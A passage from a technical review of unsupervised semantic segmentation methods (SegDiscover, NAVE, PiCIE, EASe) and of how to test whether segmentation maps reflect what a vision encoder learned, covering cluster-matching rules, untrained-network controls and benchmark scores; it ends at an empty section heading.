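On COCO-Stuff, SegDiscover first runs k-means with 200 clusters, then groups the 200 centroids into 27 final clusters, one for each labelled class. It clusters in two steps because some kinds of content spread over a wide region of latent space and others occupy a narrow one, but k-means places the border between two clusters halfway between their centroids, regardless of how far each group extends.

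Suppose the latent space has only one dimension, with six tree pieces at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and four zebra pieces at 14. We want two clusters. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances to the centroids:

| Grouping | Centroids | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| All trees together, all zebras together | 5 and 14 | 70.0 |
| The tree at 10 grouped with the zebras | 4 and 13.2 | 52.8 |

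The wrong grouping has the smaller sum. But with seven clusters, k-means can put a centroid at every occupied position. The tree centroids then form a chain with steps of 2, followed by a gap of 4 before the zebras.

Spectral clustering can find that gap. It links points by their similarity and splits them where the links are weakest. To do this, it uses the graph Laplacian, the same matrix that Rossetti and Pirri use within single images. Applying it to all the pieces would take too much computation. For 300,000 pieces, the similarity table would have 90 billion entries, while the table for 200 centroids has 40,000.

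The second stage also changes what a shared colour means. Under plain k-means, two regions of one colour have the same nearest centroid, but in SegDiscover their nearest centroids may be at opposite ends of a chain. The trees at 0 and 10 share a cluster even though the tree at 10 is closer to the zebras, which are only 4 away. The 200 clusters are therefore a better guide than the 27 to which pieces the encoder places close together.

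The clusters that Huang and colleagues show look coherent. They include zebras, street signs, water and trees on COCO-Stuff, and roads, buildings and cars on Cityscapes, where the researchers used 27 clusters from the start. COCO-Stuff has a single "person" label, but SegDiscover produced one cluster of faces and another of skiers. Huang and colleagues present this as a distinction missing from the human labels.

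This may not be entirely due to the encoder, though. A face is a patch of fairly uniform skin colour and a skier is a dark shape against snow, so the superpixel algorithm could have cut out faces in one kind of photograph and whole bodies in the other. The encoder placed the faces near one another, but it never had to separate a face from the body below it.

### Training a network on the cluster labels

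After clustering, SegDiscover gives every pixel in the original image the cluster number of its piece, which produces a segmentation map. This map is unreliable. For example, a piece of wall that looks like sky gets the sky's cluster, even when the image shows the inside of a room.

The last step tries to correct such errors. Huang and colleagues attach a decoder with four upsampling layers to the encoder and train the two together to predict the cluster numbers from whole photographs. The training minimises

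$$\ell = -\sum_{h,w} \log P_{hw}(y_{hw}),$$

where $y_{hw}$ is the cluster number at row $h$ and column $w$, and $P_{hw}(y_{hw})$ is the probability that the network gives to it. Training runs for 30 passes through COCO-Stuff or 50 through Cityscapes, with random crops, flips and changes of saturation.

A network can improve on the labels it learns from because it cannot easily reproduce errors that follow no pattern. If most pieces of indoor wall have the wall's number and a few have the sky's, the network will tend to predict "wall" for all of them, because it now has the rest of the room as evidence. Huang and colleagues call this step neural network smoothing. They use it mainly because the encoder received each piece separately, without context.

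### Scores on COCO-Stuff and Cityscapes

The main comparison is with *PiCIE*, which also trains its features on the images it segments. PiCIE alternates between clustering the features and using the cluster labels to train them, as *Shifting to Machine Supervision* (2023) explains. It also requires the labels to stay the same when an image's colours change, and to move with the image when it is shifted or rescaled.

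For scoring, SegDiscover names each cluster after the human-labeled class that covers most of its pixels, and several clusters can share a name.

| Method | COCO-Stuff mIoU | COCO-Stuff accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiCIE | 11.79 | 50.67 | 10.29 | 72.13 |
| SegDiscover before the last step | 11.55 | 49.86 | 10.65 | 70.73 |
| SegDiscover | 14.34 | 56.53 | 13.92 | 77.07 |

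The complete SegDiscover method beats PiCIE on both datasets, although its lead in Cityscapes mIoU nearly disappears if every cluster must take a different name. Without its last step, SegDiscover performs about as well as PiCIE, which is a respectable result for an encoder trained only on ImageNet and left unchanged. Huang and colleagues write that this version is slightly worse than PiCIE on both datasets. Its pixel accuracy is slightly lower on both, but its mIoU on Cityscapes is slightly higher.

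All of these scores are low by later standards. Yu and colleagues found that the final layer normalisation alone raised DINOv3's mIoU by more than SegDiscover's entire mIoU. This shows that good scores no longer require superpixels or retraining, but it doesn't prove that Yu and colleagues' procedure is better, because DINOv3 is a much stronger encoder.

To find out which parts of SegDiscover matter, Huang and colleagues ran it on COCO-Stuff with some of them removed, and they report these results:

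| Version | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels and plain k-means | 10.13 | 47.97 |
| With merging of fragments | 9.97 | 46.07 |
| With merging and two-stage clustering | 11.55 | 49.86 |
| With network training added | 12.62 | 52.53 |
| With random changes to the training images | 14.34 | 56.53 |

Merging fragments lowered both scores when the clustering was plain k-means. The loss in mIoU is tiny and could be chance, since each version has only one result, but nothing here shows that merging helps. Huang and colleagues did not test two-stage clustering without merging. Two-stage clustering added about 1.6 points of mIoU, and training the network added 2.8, most of it from the random changes to the training images.

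The number of clusters in the first stage also affects the result. The complete method had an mIoU of 11.15 with 27 clusters, 13.23 with 50, 14.83 with 100 and 14.34 with 200. With 27, the second stage has nothing left to group, so the method amounts to plain k-means followed by network training. The training adds only 1.2 points to plain k-means but 2.8 points to two-stage clustering, so the network seems to improve good labels more than poor ones.

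### How much of the map comes from the encoder?

The ablations measure how well the map matches human labels, but they give little evidence of how faithfully it reflects what the encoder has learned. The step that raises the score most also does the most harm to the map as an explanation.

Training the network changes the encoder's weights, which Huang and colleagues write as $\Phi$ before training and $\Phi'$ after. The final map reflects the encoder with weights $\Phi'$ and its decoder after dozens of passes over the dataset. If the map distinguishes a wall from the sky, the original encoder may have made that distinction, or the network may have learned it during training. Huang and colleagues nevertheless compare encoders using scores obtained after this training.

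Their highest mIoU on COCO-Stuff, 35.29, has the same limitation. They got it by training a linear classifier with human labels on top of the updated network. They don't report this score for the network before the update, so we can't tell how much of the information the original encoder already contained.

None of this is a problem if the aim is to discover concepts or to segment images well. To explain a frozen encoder, though, one has to stop before the last step. The clusters of pieces and the map made by reassembling the pieces (mIoU 11.55) are still usable. This map contains more mistakes, but its groupings depend on vectors that the original encoder computed.

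Even before refinement, the map's outlines come from the superpixel algorithm. Every pixel in a piece receives the same colour, so the encoder cannot divide a piece. It affects a boundary only by giving the pieces on either side the same colour or different ones. Replacing the encoder would leave the pieces unchanged. Huang and colleagues find that SegDiscover follows object boundaries better than PiCIE does, but the superpixel algorithm would find many of those boundaries without any encoder.

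Boubekki and colleagues object to several explanation methods that rely on an outside segmenter, writing that the resulting decomposition "does not reflect what the model learned during training". They don't discuss SegDiscover, but the objection also applies to it. One of the methods they criticize, CONE-SHAP, cuts images into superpixels with the SLIC algorithm and encodes the pieces. In CONE-SHAP's map of a photograph of two dogs, neither dog is visible.

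They also ran their object localisation test on 2007 photographs from PASCAL VOC. SLIC superpixels alone scored 43.1 and CONE-SHAP scored 47.3, so adding a trained encoder gained only about four points. Directly clustering the last-block features of the same encoder, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, scored 59.7. CONE-SHAP used ten clusters per image and direct clustering used five, which may explain some of the difference.

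The other objection is that the encoder learned from ordinary photographs, not from crops such as a piece of wall surrounded by flat colour. Boubekki and colleagues argue that masked crops probably fall outside the range of inputs the encoder was trained for, at every depth of the network. They suspect this is why a classifier given CONE-SHAP's concepts identified only 10.4% of STL-10 images correctly, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The full network reached 87.6%.

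SegDiscover's crops must be more informative than that, since its clusters contain so many zebras and street signs. Its encoders come from self-supervised training, which Huang and colleagues expect to make features stable under cropping, and this may help. The more serious difficulty is that a crop's vector shows what the encoder computes for a piece of wall in isolation, while we usually want to know what it computes for that wall as part of a room.

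Cropping may also explain the confusion between wall and sky. Without their surroundings, both may be plain pale shapes on a flat background, which an encoder could hardly distinguish. The same encoder might have distinguished them easily in the whole photograph. If so, SegDiscover's last step repairs a mistake that the cropping caused, but it also changes the encoder we wanted to study.

### Letting the encoder form the regions

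The solution is to pass the whole photograph through the encoder and group the vectors from its feature map. Each vector then contains context, and the encoder's weights can stay frozen.

Researchers had done something close to this four years before SegDiscover. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the feature vectors from a set of photographs into a matrix $A$, one row per location, and approximated it as

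$$A \approx HW, \qquad H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

The $k$ rows of $W$ serve as centroids. Each column of $H$ holds one centroid's weight at every location, and reshaping the column gives a heat map for each photograph. Because no entry is negative, the factors cannot cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret than principal components.

In photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The outlines were blurry because the network's grid was coarse, but the regions came from its features. Each set in this experiment contained only 5 to 41 photographs of the same subject, taken on one occasion. SegDiscover looked for concepts in large collections of unrelated scenes and assigned every pixel to a concept.

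Later methods pursue that goal using features from whole images. Yu et al. and Boubekki et al. cluster these features directly. *ProGuT* does the same for forest photographs. It enlarges each image to 768 by 768 pixels and takes 2,304 patch vectors from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and text. It then runs k-means with 16 clusters on the vectors from the whole collection. Each patch covers 0.04% of the image, about a fifteenth of the area of SegDiscover's smallest superpixel.

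*INSID3* also forms regions before comparing images, as SegDiscover does, but it doesn't use superpixels. It divides an image into regions by the similarity of its frozen DINOv3 features, then compares those regions with an example marked in another image.

Whole-image features bring back the positional effect that SegDiscover's crops had largely removed. *INSID3* subtracts the positional part of the features before comparing images and uses the original features for grouping within an image. This works well for finding objects, but a map made from the corrected features would hide positional information that the encoder computes. For an explanation, clustering the original features and measuring how strongly position affects the result is more informative.

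## Naming the clusters and scoring them against human labels

Before claiming that an encoder separates sky from water, someone has to decide which clusters are sky and which are water. They can look at each cluster's members, count the human labels inside it, or compare it with words.

### From a number to a name

For each centroid, Boubekki and colleagues find the training patches whose vectors lie closest to it and print them below the map, with borders in the cluster's colour. These patches are the cluster's most typical members, and the rest may look quite different. Suppose 60 of a cluster's 100 patches show grass and lie near the centroid, while the other 40 show green carpet and lie further out. The ten nearest patches would all show grass, but the name "grass" would be wrong for 40% of the cluster. A random sample of members, plus a few of the most distant ones, is a better guide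 to what the cluster contains.

Showing patches on their own can also make it hard to see why they were grouped. A viewer who sees ten pale squares cannot tell whether they share a cluster because they show cloud or because they all come from the top of the frame. Huang and colleagues outline each member in white on its full photograph, so the viewer can see where in the frame it comes from.

If the images have human labels, one can instead name each cluster after the label that covers most of its pixels. This removes the viewer's judgement from the naming but limits the names to the annotators' list. Once SegDiscover's clusters of faces and skiers are both named "person" and given the same colour, the map no longer shows the difference between them. The majority can also be slim. *InfoSeg* (2021) describes photographs of persons with motorbikes, where an algorithm without labels can hardly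 separate the two. A cluster that contains both would be named after whichever covers more pixels.

Comparing clusters with words requires an encoder such as OpenCLIP, whose image and text vectors share a space. The researcher lists candidate names, computes a vector for each, and gives every cluster the most similar name. The list can be any length, and the method requires no pixel labels. But OpenCLIP learned to match texts with whole images, so the vector of a single patch need not lie near the right word. DINO has no text encoder. To name its clusters, the researcher would have to crop out the patches in each one and pass them to OpenCLIP, and the names would then describe OpenCLIP's features for the crops. Even if DINO had grouped the patches by position, OpenCLIP would still produce a plausible noun, because some name on the list always has the highest similarity.

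### Majority matching and one-to-one matching

To score a map, one needs a rule that assigns a class to every cluster. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 80 show road, 15 building and 5 car, and the encoder's features form three clusters:

| Cluster | Road | Building | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Majority matching gives each cluster the human label most common among its pixels, so several clusters may share a label. It labels clusters A and B as road and cluster C as building, which makes 95 pixels correct.

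One-to-one matching gives every cluster a different class and chooses the pairing with the highest total score. With 27 clusters there are about $10^{28}$ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, so researchers often call this rule Hungarian matching. In the example, A becomes road and C becomes building. B has to take the remaining class, car, although it contains no car. Under this rule, the same map scores 60%.

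The mIoU changes less. Under majority matching, road has an IoU of 1, building 0.75 and car 0, which averages 58%. One-to-one matching lowers road to 45/80 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average falls to 44%.

Huang and colleagues scored SegDiscover and PiCIE both ways on Cityscapes:

| Method | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, one-to-one | mIoU, majority | mIoU, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
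| PiCIE | 72.13 | 59.88 | 10.29 | 10.15 |
| SegDiscover before network training | 70.73 | 30.77 | 10.65 | 7.56 |
| SegDiscover | 77.07 | 42.99 | 13.92 | 10.29 |

SegDiscover is five points more accurate than PiCIE under one rule and 17 points less accurate under the other. Huang and colleagues explain the lower score by noting that SegDiscover splits roads and buildings, which fill much of a street photograph, into several clusters each. The second rule lets only one of those clusters keep the right name.

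On COCO-Stuff the choice of rule matters less. Switching from majority to one-to-one matching lowers SegDiscover's accuracy from 56.53 to 49.18 and PiCIE's from 50.67 to 46.03, so SegDiscover stays ahead. But PiCIE's mIoU rises from 11.79 to 12.54. A small example shows how mIoU can rise while accuracy falls. If cluster A has 60 road pixels, and cluster B has 25 road pixels and 15 car pixels, majority matching labels both clusters "road". This gets 85 pixels right, but the IoU for car is 0 and the mIoU is 42.5%. One-to-one matching labels B "car", which gets only 75 pixels right but raises the IoU for car to 15/40 and the mIoU to 54%.

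Majority matching often leaves some classes with no cluster. With SegDiscover's default encoder, nine of the 27 COCO-Stuff classes had no cluster, including ceiling, floor and textile.

### The case for each rule

Huang and colleagues consider one-to-one matching flawed because it can name a cluster after a class that makes up little or none of it, as happens with cluster B and the cars. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) gives another example, in which sitting and standing persons fall into separate clusters, so one of the two has to be matched to some other class and receives an IoU of 0. The same would happen to SegDiscover's faces or its skiers, so the rule can count a sensible distinction as an error.

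That paper still uses one-to-one matching for most of its results and describes it as the stricter rule. Majority matching does not penalise splitting a class across clusters, so a map that gave every patch in a collection its own cluster would score close to 100% despite grouping nothing. *Unsupervised Universal Image Segmentation* (2023), which lets several clusters share a label, reports that its scores rose with the number of clusters and attributes the rise to easier matching. Scores from majority matching are therefore comparable only between maps with the same number of clusters. Huang and colleagues met this condition by giving every method as many clusters as the dataset has classes.

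One-to-one matching, for its part, lowers the score for splits that k-means may have caused. Liu, Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Imbalance-Aware Discriminative Clustering for Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, point out that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, while some classes cover far more pixels than others. The reason lies in what k-means minimises. Joining two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ vectors, with centroids a distance $d$ apart, raises the sum of squared distances by

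$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2.$$

Suppose each pixel in the 100-pixel example has one vector. Merging the two groups of road pixels adds 19.7 times the squared distance between their means to the k-means objective, while merging the cars with the buildings adds only 3.75 times the squared distance between theirs. With three centroids, the best k-means solution therefore splits the road and merges the cars with the buildings, unless the distance between cars and buildings is at least 2.3 times the distance between the two road groups. So an encoder could separate cars from buildings quite clearly and still score 60%.

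For explaining an encoder, majority matching with a fixed number of clusters seems the better choice, because wet and dry road may have different features. The table of counts is also worth publishing, because the one for clusters A, B and C shows that the road is split and the cars have no cluster of their own, which readers can't tell from the 95% or 60% figures.

### Naming segments separately in each image

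According to *TransFGU* (2021), the standard procedure matches clusters with classes once, over all the validation images. Yu and colleagues do the same over their whole test set. A cluster matched with sky therefore counts as sky in every image.

Boubekki and colleagues relaxed this requirement when they tested NAVE on COCO photographs. They gave each segment from NAVE and PiCIE the class that fitted it best in its own image. NAVE used 20 clusters and a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

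| Method and naming | mIoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PiCIE, usual matching | 14.9 | 50.3 |
| PiCIE, named per image | 31.5 | 69.9 |
| NAVE, last block, named per image | 42.7 | 76.3 |
| NAVE, last two blocks, named per image | 51.8 | 81.0 |
| NAVE, last three blocks, named per image | 82.6 | 93.5 |

The new naming more than doubled PiCIE's mIoU. Boubekki and colleagues describe NAVE's figures as an upper bound, since the names for each test image are chosen using that image's own labels. Names chosen from the photographs alone could not match the labels this well. Boubekki and colleagues add that the map from three blocks has smaller segments, which raises the score further. A small segment rarely crosses the border between two classes, so almost any map becomes accurate if it is cut finely enough and each segment is named from the labels.

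Boubekki and colleagues report that adding the shallow blocks lowers the scores when clusters must keep their names from image to image. The same blocks raise the mIoU from 42.7 to 82.6 when clusters are named separately for each image. They apparently help to trace outlines within a photograph but make it harder to recognise the same content in other photographs. Naming each image separately doesn't test whether a cluster means the same thing across images, which it must do to count as a concept.

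### What current systems score

*Excite, Attend and Segment (EASe)* (Singh, Nihal and Hoskere, 2026) reports an mIoU of 50.9 on COCO-Stuff and 32.8 on Cityscapes, both with 27 classes. Its closest competitor, DiffCut (2024), reached 49.1 and 30.6. The paper lists Hamilton and colleagues' system at 28.2 and 21.0.

EASe combines a frozen Large DINOv3 with an upsampler that Singh and colleagues trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The grouping itself needs no training:

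1. Take the image's patch vectors as starting prototypes, and merge those that are nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.97) if the upsampler's attention weights also place them in the same group.
2. Assign each pixel to a prototype. Similarity of features counts for three quarters of the decision and the attention weights for one quarter.
3. Merge similar clusters step by step, which gives a series of maps from fine to coarse.
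4. Pick the map whose level of detail is closest to that of the dataset's human labels.

Step 4 uses labels, because Singh and colleagues measure the right level of detail on annotated training images, at most 200 per dataset. The prototypes in step 1 come from one image at a time, so clusters don't correspond across images, and the matching with classes presumably also runs image by image. If so, much of the rise from 28.2 to 50.9 could come from an easier test, since Hamilton and colleagues use clusters that span the whole collection.

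*DynaGuide* (2026) and *S2-UniSeg* (2025) both train a segmentation network without labels. *DynaGuide* uses the maps of another method, DiffSeg, as provisional labels and reports 42.18 on COCO with all classes included. Its comparisons need some care because, for the stuff classes alone, it reports 45.59 but claims to outperform a method that it lists at 54.10. *S2-UniSeg* also claims to outperform earlier methods on COCO-Stuff.

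Even the score of one older method varies from paper to paper. PiCIE's mIoU on COCO photographs is 14.9 in the comparison by Boubekki and colleagues, 14.4 in *DynaGuide*, and 12.54 or 11.79 in the tests by Huang and colleagues, depending on the matching rule. Huang and colleagues think the original PiCIE results are too high because the evaluation used only the centre of each image. Hamilton and colleagues also score a central square of 320 by 320 pixels. The choice of photographs also affects the score. *TransFGU* notes that earlier work used only 2,175 COCO-Stuff images, selected because stuff covers at least 75% of their pixels. Scores on such images mostly measure how well a method separates backgrounds.

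### Why a higher score need not mean a better explanation

Singh and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the same upsampled DINOv3 features. On ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, k-means with 200 clusters followed by step-by-step merging scored 33.5. Smoothing the edges of the regions raised this to 40.6, and the complete EASe procedure scored 49.4. Because the features were the same each time, the gain of about 16 points came from the grouping method and is not evidence that the encoder had learned more.

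A method can also raise its score by removing a distinction that the encoder makes. If SegDiscover merged its face and skier clusters, this would free a cluster for a class that has none, and the one-to-one score would probably rise. But the map would no longer show that the two kinds of picture have different features.

Yu and colleagues found another example when they clustered two sizes of DINOv2 with registers, a version with extra tokens that can hold information about the whole image. With 97 clusters, the Base version mostly grouped animals by species, such as cats, elephants and horses. The Large version grouped faces with faces and legs with legs, across species. It would score lower against species labels, even though its grouping by body parts is just as real. In their tests, Large encoders consistently beat their Base versions at finding matching points in two photographs, but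 often had a lower mIoU.

High agreement with labels is still some evidence that the features at least partly reflect image content. Without that, a simple clustering of frozen features probably could not recover human classes across thousands of varied photographs. Separating the effect of training from that of colour and position requires a control with an untrained network.

A low score is harder to interpret. The encoder may not distinguish the classes, or it may distinguish them along directions that contribute little to the distances k-means uses. There may be too few clusters, or the matching rule may have given good clusters the wrong names. The labels can also be the problem. *InfoSeg* shows a photograph in which the annotators labelled a stone wall as "wall" and the houses as "building". A map that puts both in one cluster loses points, even though it may reflect a reasonable similarity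 between two stone surfaces.

Training a linear classifier on the same features with human labels can help show whether a low score comes from the encoder or the clustering. With such a classifier, SegDiscover's retrained network more than doubled its mIoU on COCO-Stuff, so its features contained much more information about the human classes than the clusters had captured. If the classifier had scored no higher than the clusters, the encoder would have been a more likely cause, although a linear classifier can miss distinctions that a more flexible one would find.

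## Testing whether the map depends on what the encoder learned

A map can agree well with human labels even if little of it comes from training. Sky is usually pale and smooth, so a method that uses only colour will often separate it from a roof. To find out how much of a map comes from training, researchers have to change or remove what the encoder learned and see whether the map changes.

### Controls from research on saliency maps

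Saliency maps raised the same problem earlier. As *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) recounts, Adebayo and colleagues observed that an edge detector's output can look like a coherent explanation even though it is unrelated to the network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network, layer by layer in a cascade, or in a single layer. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot be showing anything the network learned. Another test compares the original network's maps with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two well-regarded methods, Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

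These tests need some adjustment for segmentation maps. A self-supervised encoder has no labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent is to train it on different images. Comparing the maps also takes more care, because cluster 3 in one map may correspond to cluster 5 in another. A suitable measure is the adjusted Rand index. It goes through all pairs of pixels and checks whether both maps put the pair in one cluster, or both in two. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which the maps agree, and $E$ the share expected from unrelated maps with clusters of the same sizes, then

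$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R-E}{1-E},$$

which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The choice of images matters as well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation depend on the task and the data. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. Results for segmentation maps probably depend on the images too. Almost any method will isolate a single dark bird against a bright sky, so a trained and an untrained encoder may produce the same map of it. A cyclist in dark clothes in front of a dark car would be a better test.

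### Scoring segments against objects

The main controls for segmentation maps come from Boubekki and colleagues, who tested how well the segments of NAVE, their clustering method, match objects in photographs where people had already drawn a box around each object. They drew a box around every segment and picked the segment whose box fit an object best. The score is the percentage of photographs in which those two boxes have an intersection over union above 50%.

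The evaluation uses the correct answer to choose the segment, which inflates the method's scores. A real localisation system has to work out which region is the object without that help. *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering* (2024), an earlier version of the NAVE paper, acknowledges that the scores are presumably higher than proper localisation would give. Large objects also make it easy to score well. If an object's box covers 60% of the photograph, a box around the whole frame has an overlap of 0.6.

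There are two ways to draw the box. The "outer" box encloses the whole segment. The "inner" box is centred on the median position of the segment's pixels and extends on each axis only as far as the nearer end of the segment. Suppose a segment covers a dog and its lead and runs from column 0 to column 100, with its median at column 30. The outer box is 100 columns wide, while the inner one runs from column 0 to column 60 and leaves out most of the lead. Boubekki and colleagues mainly report inner boxes. These are their results with five clusters, on PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and on 20,000 COCO photographs:

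| Source of the segments | VOC07, inner box | VOC07, outer box | COCO, inner box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S trained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 74.9 | 64.1 |
| ViT-S, untrained | 45.2 | 52.9 | 48.0 |
| ViT-S trained on STL-10 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-S trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 | 49.4 | 42.7 |
| SLIC superpixels | 43.1 | 53.3 | 38.5 |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | 44.1 | 52.8 | 48.6 |

ViT-S and ViT-B are the Small and Base sizes of the vision transformer.

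### Untrained encoders and superpixels

On VOC07, the small transformer scored 68.7 after training on ImageNet and 45.2 with random weights. The 23.5-point difference is good evidence that its maps depend on training, although the model reached about two thirds of the trained score without any learning.

An untrained transformer can produce a map because its random weights retain information about the image. The first step multiplies each patch's pixel values by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between patches. Patches with similar colours therefore start with similar vectors, and each later layer adds to those vectors instead of replacing them. Clustering the output can then recover regions of similar colour, much as a superpixel algorithm does.

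On VOC07 the two controls score about the same, but on COCO the untrained transformer scores 9.5 points higher than the superpixels. A researcher who compared the trained encoder only with superpixels would attribute a gain of 25.6 points on COCO to training, even though the untrained transformer achieves more than a third of that gain. The untrained transformer is the more informative control because it has the same patches, layers and clustering as the trained encoder.

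For the same reason, each architecture needs its own untrained control. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) found that a ResNet-50 with random weights can locate objects, sometimes several in one photograph, while random vision transformers fall far behind trained ones. The paper's conjecture is that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so a deep stack of convolutions is more likely to set background activations to zero. Boubekki and colleagues' comparison of architectures includes an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but no untrained one, so it is hard to tell how much of the ResNet-50's score comes from training. Yu and colleagues' benchmark has no untrained encoder of any architecture.

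The size of the gap also depends on the number of clusters. On VOC07, Boubekki and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Clusters | ViT-S, untrained | ViT-S, ImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.6 | 62.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 68.7 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 41.7 | 66.0 | 24.3 |

The untrained network does best with three clusters, perhaps because large segments fit large objects by chance, while the trained network does best with five. Testing only with three clusters would have made the effect of training look much weaker.

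Boubekki and colleagues also compared NAVE with other ways of extracting concepts, including CRAFT and CONE-SHAP, on the same encoder, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO. On VOC07, CONE-SHAP barely beat plain superpixels, whereas NAVE scored 59.7 with the encoder's last block, 63.5 with the last two and 60.5 with the last three. The encoder's features contained more information about objects than CONE-SHAP's segments showed, so a score close to the superpixel baseline can be due to the explanation method rather than the encoder.

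### Changing the training images

If the maps reflect what an encoder learned, one trained on unsuitable images should produce worse maps of photographs. The ViT-S trained on chest X-rays scored 42.8 on VOC07, slightly below the untrained network, and 42.7 on COCO, more than five points below it. Training on X-rays changed the weights but did not make the encoder better at separating objects in photographs. The encoder trained on STL-10 scored about the same as the untrained network on VOC07 and three points higher on COCO.

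The researchers also examined a single STL-10 photograph of a person in front of a car. They made 20 maps of it with each of three ResNet18 encoders: one untrained, one trained on STL-10 and one trained on ImageNet. They filled every segment with its average colour and averaged each encoder's 20 maps. The more often a region was merged with its surroundings instead of forming its own segment, the more its colour blends into theirs in the average.

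The untrained encoder's map showed no visible person. With ten clusters, the person appeared as a pink silhouette for both trained encoders, but with five clusters the silhouette was clear only for the one trained on ImageNet. Boubekki and colleagues explain this difference by the classes in each dataset: STL-10 has a class for cars but none for people, while ImageNet has both. However, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet has no general class for people, only a few specific ones such as "scuba diver". The ImageNet encoder may have learned to separate people because they appear in so many of the photographs, or because ImageNet is far larger than STL-10. The experiment shows that the training set affects the map, but it cannot isolate the effect of the missing class.

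### The larger transformer

The ImageNet-trained ViT-B scored 44.1 on VOC07, 24.6 points less than the smaller ViT-S and about the same as superpixels. The number of clusters doesn't explain the low score. ViT-B scored 49.6 with three clusters and 39.8 with seven, both times a little below the untrained ViT-S.

Boubekki and colleagues suggest that ViT-B is too large for its training task. They think it may have learned spurious concepts that are of little use elsewhere and make the relevant information hard for NAVE to extract. A ViT-B from DINOv2, trained on a more general task and many more images, scored 63.8, which fits their explanation and shows that the architecture alone isn't responsible. But they did not test the explanation directly, and another possible explanation is that the two ImageNet models could differ in how they were trained as well as in size.

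The choice of layer may also matter. A standard transformer classifier predicts the label from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave its last block never reach the classification head. Training shapes them only indirectly, through weights that they share with the class token. NAVE clusters exactly these tokens. In Yu and colleagues' matching task, a supervised Base-size transformer did best at layer 9, so repeating the localisation test there would show whether the information was present earlier in the network. (The small transformer scored well at its last block, so this cannot be the whole story.)

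Whatever the cause, the result shows that map quality is not a simple measure of how much an encoder has learned. A score well above the matching untrained network's is evidence that training improved the map. A score close to the untrained network's may mean that the encoder learned little about objects, that it arranges what it learned in a way k-means cannot recover, or that the clustering used the wrong layer.

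Training may have changed the ViT-B's maps even though it didn't improve their score. Comparing the trained ViT-B's maps with those of an untrained ViT-B, using the adjusted Rand index, would show whether the maps depend on training.

### Repeating the clustering

A difference between two encoders means little if repeating the procedure with one of them produces differences just as large. The starting centroids, the random weights of an untrained control, and the training of the encoder itself all involve chance.

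Boubekki and colleagues say they noticed no significant variance when they restarted k-means, but they give no spread for the localisation scores. Their tables contain two sets of results for the same DINO ViT-S with five clusters and inner boxes: 62.7 and 63.1 on VOC07, and 62.3 and 64.3 on VOC 2012. If these come from separate runs, chance can shift a score by a point or two. That is far less than the 23.5-point gap between the trained and untrained ViT-S, but it is enough to make a ranking of the untrained network, the X-ray network and the superpixels on VOC07 unreliable, because their scores are within 2.4 points of one another.

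For an untrained control, one should also draw the random weights several times, as *A Random CNN Sees Objects* does with three trials. Repeating the training of a large encoder takes far more compute. Without repeated training runs, however, a difference between two encoders may be specific to those sets of weights and therefore weak evidence about their training methods.

### Predicting the class from the map

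Boubekki and colleagues also tested whether their maps contain information about the image's class. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier, clustered its features, and recorded the share of each map that each cluster covers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted the class from these shares alone, without using the photograph or the clusters' positions in it.

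The forest was about as accurate as the network on two datasets and more accurate on a third. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the forest using the last three blocks was right 98.7% of the time, against 99.4% for the network. On STL-10, it came within two points of the network. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the forest reached 66.0% and the network 56.8%.

The clusters therefore contain the information needed to tell the species apart. But the result doesn't show that the network uses the clusters to make its predictions, and the CUB200 figures suggest that it classifies images differently from the forest. On at least 9.2% of the test images, the forest must have been right and the network wrong. A faithful model of the network's decisions would have repeated its mistakes. One could test whether the forest can be such a model by training it to predict the network's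 answers and counting how often the two agree.

The gap between present and used is easy to see in the final layer of a ResNet-50. The network averages the feature vectors over the image, giving a vector $\bar{f}$ with 2,048 entries, and computes the 200 class scores as

$$s = W\bar{f} + b.$$

Since $W$ has 200 rows, $\bar{f}$ can change along at least 1,848 independent directions without affecting any score. K-means uses distances along all 2,048. Suppose water and foliage differ along one of the directions that don't affect the scores. The clusters would separate water from foliage, and the forest could learn that water makes a gull more likely than a woodpecker. But removing the difference along that direction would not change the network's answer.

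### Altering the features

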